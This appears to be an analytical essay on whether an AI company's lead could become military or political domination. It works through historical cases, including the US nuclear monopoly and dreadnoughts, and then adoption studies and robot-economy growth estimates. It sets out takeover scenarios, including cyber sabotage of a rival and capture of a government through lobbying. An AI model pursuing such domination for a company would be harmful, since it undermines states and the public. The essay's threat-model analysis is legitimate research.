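A lag longer than the lead is especially risky, because rivals then have the technology before the leader can use it. Suppose a company is four months ahead, and both it and its rival need a year to put a technology to use. The company will still be first, but it will be the only user for just four months, from month 12 to month 16. A rival that needs only eight months will start using the technology at the same time as the company, and one that needs six will start two months earlier. With a three-year lead and no leaks, the company would be the only user for at least two years, however fast its rival was.

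The same rule holds for a technology that keeps improving. If each side's forces use what its laboratories had two years ago, the leader's forces are exactly as far ahead as its laboratories are.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The four-year American monopoly was longer than the three-year lead in the debate about AI, but for most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official figures. The unofficial estimates in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the American environmental group NRDC, are higher but rise in a similar way.

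| Year | Official stockpile | NRDC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 |

Defeating the Soviet Union would have taken an estimated 400 bombs, according to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002). The United States did not have that many until 1951, two years after it lost its nuclear monopoly.

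Production was one reason. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes how the graphite in the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, expanded during heavy use in 1945 and bent the tubes that held the uranium. The army shut down the oldest of the three reactors in 1946 to keep it in reserve and ran the other two at reduced power. Hanford's chemical plants extracted the plutonium but dumped the remaining uranium with the waste, although ore was scarce.

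On 3 April 1947, President Truman learned how weak the arsenal was. The Commission, a civilian agency that had taken over the programme three months earlier, considered the number of bombs so sensitive that it left the number blank in its report to him. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, told him the number aloud. Truman also learned from the report that none of the bombs were assembled. The civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and their military replacements had not finished training.

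Adapting aircraft also took time. By the end of the war, the air force had modified 46 B-29 bombers to carry atomic bombs, but only 23 remained in service by late 1946. The modifications were so improvised that no two of these aircraft were alike. Loading was also awkward. Crews lowered the bomb into a pit, parked the aircraft over it and hoisted the bomb inside.

The air force also lacked trained people. Late in 1947, only two teams could assemble bombs. Planners estimated that a forward base would need 60 hours to get the first bomb ready and more than a day for each one after that. At that rate, a single base would have taken over two weeks to load all 13 bombs in the official stockpile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Air Command* reports that few of the command's 16 bomber groups had enough people or were ready to operate at the end of that year. But by January 1949, the command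 had six assembly teams and more than 120 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare.

Finally, the government had to reorganise. The air force became a separate service in September 1947, during a dispute with the army and the Commission over who should store the bombs, assemble them and train the crews. The Commission had legal custody, and only the president could order it to hand bombs over to the military.

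Secrecy made all of this slower. The FBI had to investigate mechanics before they could work near restricted equipment, and one air force alone needed clearances for 8,500 men. Engineers modified a new bomber, the B-45, to carry the bomb but got the design wrong because they had faulty data. In 1947 General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime Manhattan Project, resisted training another 114 officers to supervise atomic missions because he thought so many would endanger security. Tighter secrecy may delay a leak, but it also lengthens the lag. The secrecy around the bomb was partly futile, because Soviet spies had already obtained the plutonium bomb's design in 1945.

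Private companies did much of the work. General Electric ran Hanford, and Monsanto made the neutron initiators that start the chain reaction. The Commission's general manager complained that General Electric was too interested in power reactors and not interested enough in plutonium, so the companies could slow the programme down. Their expertise earned them good contracts but did not give them control of the weapon. By law, the president decided how many bombs to make.

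### How the Soviet Union caught up

American experts disagreed widely about how long the US atomic monopoly would last (Holloway 1996). Groves had suggested it might last as long as 20 years. The Soviet test came nearly three years sooner than American experts had predicted, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

Espionage helped, though stolen information was not easy to use. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's director, could not tell his scientists about the spying. He suggested promising ideas in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues then did their own research on them. Stalin and his ministers knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency, even when the first American test was near.

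After Hiroshima changed Soviet leaders' minds about the bomb, Stalin immediately authorised a crash programme and told Kurchatov he could have anything he asked for, according to The New York Review of Books. By then Kurchatov also had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The United States had used the bomb on a small scale within weeks of having it, and the Soviet Union responded by working much harder on its own. A country or company that is ahead may lose part of its lead this way if it reveals an advantage before it can fully exploit it.

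The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, gives more credit to the country's excellent pre-war physics and to a planned economy that could concentrate people, materials and money on one goal. The two explanations are compatible, because Soviet scientists had the American design in 1945 but still had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium. Their first production reactor did not start up until June 1948, 14 months before their first bomb test.

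Without the spies, the Soviet test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951, when the American stockpile would have been between 300 and 440 bombs, compared with 170 in 1949. So the leak may have deprived the United States of its only chance to have 400 bombs while no other country had any.

### Why the monopoly did not bring domination

In May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, a committee of six officers reported to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff on what an atomic attack could achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. The officers expected the bombing to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill as many as 2.7 million people.

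They did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender. Most of its people would probably resent the United States more and become more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance quickly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later, as fuel and other supplies ran short. Even these estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the question of whether the bombers could get through was left to a separate study. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, although they expected the Soviet oil industry to suffer more than industry as a whole, and thought nobody could estimate the psychological effects with confidence.

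Harmon and colleagues still considered the bomb the only way to inflict serious damage quickly, and they thought using it early would help other forces win the war. But the United States would have needed those other forces, and it had sent most of them home after 1945. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four and a half million men under arms, although some historians think such figures exaggerated the threat.

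The formula helps to distinguish the monopoly from the period when the bomb might have been decisive. If the United States needed 400 bombs, its implementation lag was about six years, from 1945 to 1951. In 1950 American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. They thought, very tentatively, that 200 bombs on the right targets might knock the United States out of a war. That would make the Soviet lag five to six years. The American lead was four years, so the period of sole use was three to four years (4 + 5 − 6, or 4 + 6 − 6).

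But those years ran from 1951 to the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union already had some bombs of its own. The United States therefore didn't have enough weapons until after its monopoly had ended. Both thresholds are guesses, and a different one would change the dates. For example, a leader that needed only 50 bombs would have had them a year before the first Soviet test.

The American arsenal kept growing more destructive after that. In the mid-1950s the Pentagon's weapons evaluation group, WSEG, estimated that planned attacks would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc, about 22 times the highest death toll in the 1949 study, and destroy 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities. But by then the Soviet Union could also do terrible damage in return.

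Scholars disagree about how far the shortage of bombs explains American restraint. Harry Borowski's *A Hollow Threat* (1982) emphasises how unprepared the bomber force was. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester gives more weight to American reluctance to start a war, and treats the failure to exploit the monopoly as needing explanation. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), traces growing moral revulsion against any use of nuclear weapons.

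Holloway, who pays more attention to the Soviet side, argues that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but less cooperative, because Stalin did not want to seem frightened. The Berlin blockade fits this account. Soviet forces closed the land routes to the city's western sectors in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, and kept them closed for 11 months, but they did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city. Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

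In a 1988 article on American strategy, Marc Trachtenberg found that officials felt too weak to risk a major war in 1950 and became more confident as their forces grew over the next few years. His account fits the dates from the formula and suggests that the lag mattered to these officials. However, the lag cannot fully explain why the United States did not attack, since it did not attack in 1952 or 1953 either.

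### Ironclads and dreadnoughts

Warships were among Kokotajlo's best examples of rapid obsolescence. He wrote that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, because a single new ship could defeat an entire old fleet. But a commenter under his essay pointed out that a better design did not seem to give a navy much of an advantage. Once a new type of ship appeared, every country with enough shipyards switched to it, and the race began again.

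An early battle between ironclads, ships with iron armour, supports the commenter's view. In July 1861, early in the American Civil War, the Confederate navy ordered a captured steam frigate converted into the ironclad *Virginia*. On 8 March 1862, the *Virginia* destroyed two wooden warships that could do it little harm. The next day it met the Union's own ironclad, the *Monitor*, and the two ships fought to a draw.

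The Confederates started 85 days earlier but needed 240 days to get the *Virginia* into battle. The Union, which had better foundries and knew about the *Virginia*, needed 156 days from signing the contract. The formula gives the *Virginia* one day as the only ironclad in the fight (85 + 156 − 240), which matches what happened.

France had a longer lead over Britain. Its *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, entered service in 1860, a year before HMS *Warrior*. But *Warrior* was much larger and had an iron hull, while *Gloire* was a wooden ship covered in armour. Ironclads made Britain's wooden battleships obsolete, but its shipyards and ironworks were still useful and gave it far more capacity than France to build iron ships. By the end of the decade, Britain had the stronger ironclad fleet.

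HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, was faster than earlier battleships and carried ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four. It could fire eight of them to one side, so at long range it had the firepower of about two older battleships. That was a great improvement, but Kokotajlo's definition of obsolescence would require it to defeat an entire fleet, and it was nowhere near powerful enough to do that.

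Britain got *Dreadnought* into service 14 months after starting construction, partly by using gun turrets intended for two older-style battleships. Germany began its first comparable ship, *Nassau*, about 22 months after Britain began *Dreadnought* and took 26 months to complete it. Britain therefore had such a ship in service for about 34 months before Germany did (22 + 26 − 14), and 12 of those months came from building faster than Germany.

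By the time *Nassau* was ready in October 1909, Britain had seven ships with a main armament entirely of heavy guns: four battleships and three faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. They never gave Britain anything like world domination. Most ships in every navy, including Britain's, were still older types. Designs could also age quickly. Britain completed the two battleships whose turrets had gone to *Dreadnought* in 1908, two years after *Dreadnought* had made them obsolete.

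The idea was also known outside Britain. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had published a similar proposal in 1903, and the American and Japanese navies were planning ships with more heavy guns before anyone had seen *Dreadnought*. Britain led because it built such a ship sooner, and rivals with the money and industry could build their own.

Germany could do so, although it had to widen the Kiel Canal to let the bigger ships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, which took until the summer of 1914. By then Britain had roughly three dreadnoughts and battlecruisers for every two German ones. The new design restarted the race, but Britain stayed ahead because it had more shipyards and kept spending. A company that depended on other people's factories could not count on winning a restarted race in the same way.

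### Who can adopt a military technology

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a general explanation for such differences. He argues that a state that wants to adopt a military innovation needs enough money to buy or build it, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. In a passage quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he claims that these two requirements influence how fast and how far an innovation spreads, and how it affects international politics.

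Horowitz expects innovations that are expensive but require little reorganisation to favour countries that are already rich and powerful. Battleships come close to this case, since a navy that had run older battleships could learn to run dreadnoughts. If an innovation requires great changes in organisation, an established power may struggle to use it and may be overtaken by a more flexible newcomer. In the terms used here, money mostly determines how long production takes, while the ability to reorganise affects the rest of the lag.

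Aircraft carriers, which Horowitz also studies, show how an inventor can lose its lead. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But it had just put its naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, which gave them low priority, and the navy did not regain full control until 1939. The American and Japanese navies built up their own air arms and learned to use carriers together as a striking force. In December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers and more than 350 aircraft, an operation that Britain could not have matched. The followers overtook Britain by reorganising around the carrier faster, without needing to steal the idea.

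But the ability to reorganise is hard to measure. Horowitz also applied his theory to suicide bombing, which is cheap but which many armed groups have been unwilling to adopt. He used a group's age to gauge its rigidity, while critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for international security scholars, argue that size would be a better measure. If researchers cannot agree on how to measure flexibility in past cases, they will struggle to predict how long a particular army or company would need to reorganise.

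The theory suggests that a rich AI company might meet the financial requirement and reorganise its own staff quickly, but its technology would not win a war until an armed force had changed its training and operations too. If that force belongs to the host state, the company's implementation lag depends on how quickly generals and officials change their habits. The company could avoid this dependence only by creating its own force, which the host state would probably notice.

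Countries that can't adopt an innovation have other options. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power* lists the ones Horowitz considers: countering the innovation, forming alliances and moving towards neutrality. A counter can end the leader's advantage long before anyone copies its technology. Germany never caught up with Britain in battleships, but in early 1917 its submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than Britain and its allies could replace them, and Britain's battleships could do little to stop the submarines.

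## How quickly AI capability becomes power

A developer can put a new AI model to work on thousands of computers the day it finishes training, but military power takes longer to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the steps people usually assume, in which AI automates most labour, this produces huge economic and technological superiority, and that superiority becomes military. They question whether the winner could dominate everyone else this way. Even if it could, each step involves a lag, which may be weeks for a computer program and more than a decade for a new fighter aircraft.

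### The case for long lags

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", an essay comparing AI to electricity. It became the best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly, and they explained their view further in a guide that September. They call AI "normal" because, as with other powerful technologies, its benefits and dangers appear when people put it to use, which takes much longer than inventing it.

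*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation for the World Bank, distinguishes between inventing a method, applying it in a product and adopting the product, and gives examples of each stage and of what slows it down. Adoption requires individuals to change how they work, which takes a long time, and organisations and laws to adapt, which can take even longer.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
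|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Application | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. He and Kapoor argue that AI can't shorten that time just by improving itself, because many of the obstacles are outside the AI. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay. They also find that AI often speeds up work that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation or another constraint still holds up the rest.

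Slow adoption might slow invention too. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did. Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes the essay to mean that each round of AI progress can't begin until the last one has been widely deployed. If so, a company that kept its best models to itself would lose experience as well as income. But *Lab vs. Life* also mentions the counterargument that an AI with superhuman programming skills might have picked up general abilities that let it advance in other fields with little feedback.

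*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. That caveat matters more given METR's finding that AI has probably sped up Anthropic's research.

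Their argument is also about benefits to society, whereas domination depends on relative strength. They observe that AI may only intensify an arms race in fields such as law, where both sides would produce more documents and nobody would gain. But if only one side had the AI, it could win more cases without any benefit to society.

### What surveys and productivity studies show

AI has spread through American business fairly slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would be using it by early 2031, though adoption rarely proceeds at a constant rate.

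The number of users can overstate how much people use AI. Narayanan cites an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Assuming that AI saves a quarter of the time people spend using it, he estimates that it raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Sometimes a company can remove such a delay by changing its product. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. According to the guide to AI as Normal Technology, use of reasoning rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically selects when to reason, so users did not have to learn anything.

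*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of AI's help with programming reaches finished software. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work alone.

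| Activity | Increase over developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8-fold |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

So coding activity, measured by saved changes, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The most likely reason is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that neither is much use without the other. For a single stage of production, it gives

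Y = [w × X^(−3) + (1 − w) × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where Y is final output, X is the AI's contribution, H is human effort and w is the weight of the AI's part. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and all the quantities start at 1. If X grows without limit while H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.26. If the human part has a weight of one-tenth, Y can rise to 2.15. A company whose AI already produces far more than its staff can check would therefore gain more by finding a way to do without the check than by making the AI faster still.

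Releasing software doesn't mean anyone will use it, either. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or customers may need longer to find them.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. That is a serious gap here, because a leading AI company might do much of its most important work that way.

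### A company using its own model

Anthropic has published one detailed example of such work. It owns Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and that its coding tool, Claude Code, depends on. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Bun's code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. He estimated that a small team would have needed a year. Sumner was the only engineer in charge, but he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

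He spent about three hours planning with Claude and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes later, the copies of Claude were interfering with one another's work, and he had to ban certain commands. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the main translation then took about two days. None of the new code worked yet, and Claude spent another 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compilation errors. Much of the remaining time went into getting the program to pass its tests.

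The task suited AI unusually well. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and an existing set of tests with a million checks showed whether it did. A company that wanted to run a ministry or design a weapon would have no such tests. Sumner also works for Anthropic, so he had a reason to present its model favourably.

Anthropic began using the new version in Claude Code on 17 June, 44 days after Sumner started the translation. Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than any regular public release. If a human team had taken a year to translate the code and the same 33 days to get it into use, the whole project would have taken 398 days. By that comparison, Claude made the translation about 33 times faster but the whole project only nine times faster.

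Average adoption rates are a poor guide to how quickly an AI company could use its own models. The Census Bureau surveys restaurants and builders as well as software companies, and most of them buy AI that is already on sale and have to learn how to use it. An AI company doesn't need to negotiate with a supplier, wait for a public release or worry about revealing its secrets to an outside developer. Its staff already know the model, and they can train it further if it fails at something. The company might also need only a few uses of AI to dominate, if they were the right ones, even if most other firms hadn't adopted it.

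Most of what an AI company can do in-house is write software and develop better AI. Almost everything else requires cooperation from people who don't work for it.

### The slowest step in each field

In most fields, AI can speed up the early steps more easily than the last ones. The examples in the table are only rough guides, because they happened under very different conditions and most of them did not involve AI.

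| Field | Slowest step | How long an example took |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Testing and release | 44 days for Bun |
| Cyber operations | Learning how the target works | About two years for the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges |
| Research | Experiments and trials | 11 months for Moderna's Covid vaccine |
| Persuasion | Waiting for people to vote | Two to six years between elections to a US federal office |
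| Running organisations | Changing how people work | Almost 40 years for electric power in American factories |
| Weapons | Development and production | Almost 12 years for a major American programme |
| Factories | Building and equipping the plant | Four and a half years for TSMC's first plant in Arizona |

A cyberweapon is software, so a company could write one quickly, but the attacker also has to understand a particular target. David Sanger of The New York Times reported that the American and Israeli operation against Iran's uranium centrifuges began in 2006 and first damaged machines in 2008. The planners built a replica of part of the Iranian plant to practise on. AI might speed up such work, but someone would still need to find out what was inside the plant. Defenders can also use AI, as Anthropic's partners did when they repaired their software with Claude Mythos Preview. But many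 organisations are slow to install repairs, which may give attackers a temporary advantage.

Research can be very fast when a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a program, but research on the physical world has to wait for experiments. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of when the virus's genetic sequence was published, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An AI that could design vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days of those 11 months. AI could save far more time in ordinary drug research if it avoided failures, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

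Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Kokotajlo's scenario, in which a company gains control of a government through lobbying, doesn't require AI to do so, because legislators may well believe that helping the company is in their interest. AI can address millions of voters at once, but they still have to wait for an election, so a company might need less time to win over officials already in office. AI's effects are also hard to predict. The guide to AI as Normal Technology observes that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by September 2025, while few foresaw the mental health problems that some chatbot users developed.

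The first American power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors did not provide half of the power in the country's factories until about 1919. The economist Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that many owners at first put one big motor where the steam engine had been. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. AI may differ most from earlier technologies in its ability to run organisations.

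AI can do some of the adapting itself, unlike an electric motor, which couldn't help its owner redesign the factory. It can read a firm's records, connect old computer systems and explain new procedures to the staff. Forethought points out that once an AI can do a job, an employer can take on as many equally skilled copies as it likes without having to search for them. A firm of AIs could grow from 100 workers to 10,000 just by adding chips, without having to recruit and train another 9,900 people.

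People would still have to give those copies authority to sign contracts, spend money and issue orders. Forethought expects that if AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, governments and most industries outside software will have adopted little AI by then. OpenAI has tried to speed up adoption by sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. This helps those customers, but OpenAI can reach only as many as it has engineers for.

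Weapons usually take the longest. The US Government Accountability Office calculated in 2025 that major American weapons programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. Countries at war can move much faster. Ukraine had only a few drone makers when Russia invaded in February 2022, and in 2024 it built about two million drones. But the Ukrainian government wanted those drones and paid for many of them, and hundreds of companies made them.

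### Robots that build robots

A company could depend less on other people's workers if robots could build factories and more robots. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the factories and robots together make a copy of themselves about once a year. In the third, microscopic machines build almost anything the laws of physics allow.

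*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Forethought's podcast interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, introduces the method.

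A simplified example shows how this could produce such fast growth. Suppose machines and buildings worth $100 produce $70 of goods a year, after subtracting the cost of materials and repairs, and the owners reinvest all of this in more machines and buildings. The stock then doubles in about a year (ln 2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.99). If the owners reinvest only half, doubling takes about two years. Binder finds that doubling takes roughly a year even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and doesn't consider a shortage of raw materials a hard barrier.

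Robot production today is far from that pace. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* calculates that output doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely by type of robot. Output cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are not in short supply, but the precise gears in robot joints currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times present output, or nearly five doublings, which would take about 15 years at the average rate. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

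Annual doubling is therefore an estimate for an economy that nobody has built yet. The first automated factories will need land, permits, machine tools and electricity from other people. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had asked to join the grid nearly five years earlier. A company can sometimes avoid this wait. In 2024 xAI got its first Memphis data centre running in 122 days, partly by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. The county health department did not issue a permit for 15 of the turbines until July 2025. Officials might have been less lenient with a company they feared.

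Another country might also be better at building factories. Forethought suggests that China may be able to expand industrial production faster than the United States. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI but still become the dominant industrial power. An American AI company's ideas might then make a foreign rival's factories stronger than those in its own country.

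### The same lead in software and in weapons

The lag formula shows that a rival's speed matters much more in a slow field. Suppose a company is four months ahead, slightly more than some recent leads of about 100 days in public models, and nothing leaks. Assume that both sides need 1.5 months to put a software advance to use, as Anthropic did with Bun, and 36 months to build a factory and produce enough robotic weapons to matter. The 36 months is only an assumption.

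| | Software | Robotic weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Leader starts using it | Month 1.5 | Month 36 |
| Follower starts, if equally fast | Month 5.5 | Month 40 |
| Follower starts, if it needs 20 per cent less time | Month 5.2 | Month 32.8 |

If both sides take equally long to put a new AI capability to use, the leader has four months alone with it, in software or in weapons. If the follower needs 20 per cent less time, the leader loses only nine days of that advantage in software, but in weapons the follower is ready more than three months before the leader. Even a follower that could use new software instantly would leave the leader 2.5 months alone. If AI cut the leader's work on weapons from 36 months to 12, and the follower's in proportion, the leader would have 1.6 months alone against the faster follower.

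A four-month lead would also be too short for an industrial explosion to create an overwhelming advantage at the pace Binder estimates. If both sides' robot economies double every year and the leader's starts four months earlier, the leader's will be 1.26 times as large as the follower's. With a three-year lead, it would be eight times as large. Davidson and MacAskill also consider the case for weekly doubling. At that rate, a four-month lead would make the leader's robot economy more than 100,000 times as large, if resources did not run out first.

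A company might use its advantage in a fast field to gain time in a slow one. If cyber sabotage delayed its rival's work by a year, for example, its lead in the table would grow from four months to 16. It would then have almost nine months alone with robotic weapons, even against the faster follower. But it would have to spend three years building the weapons without its host government or any other state stopping it, and governments can act much sooner. Binder notes that the United States temporarily placed Claude Fable 5 under export controls within days of its release because of its hacking abilities.
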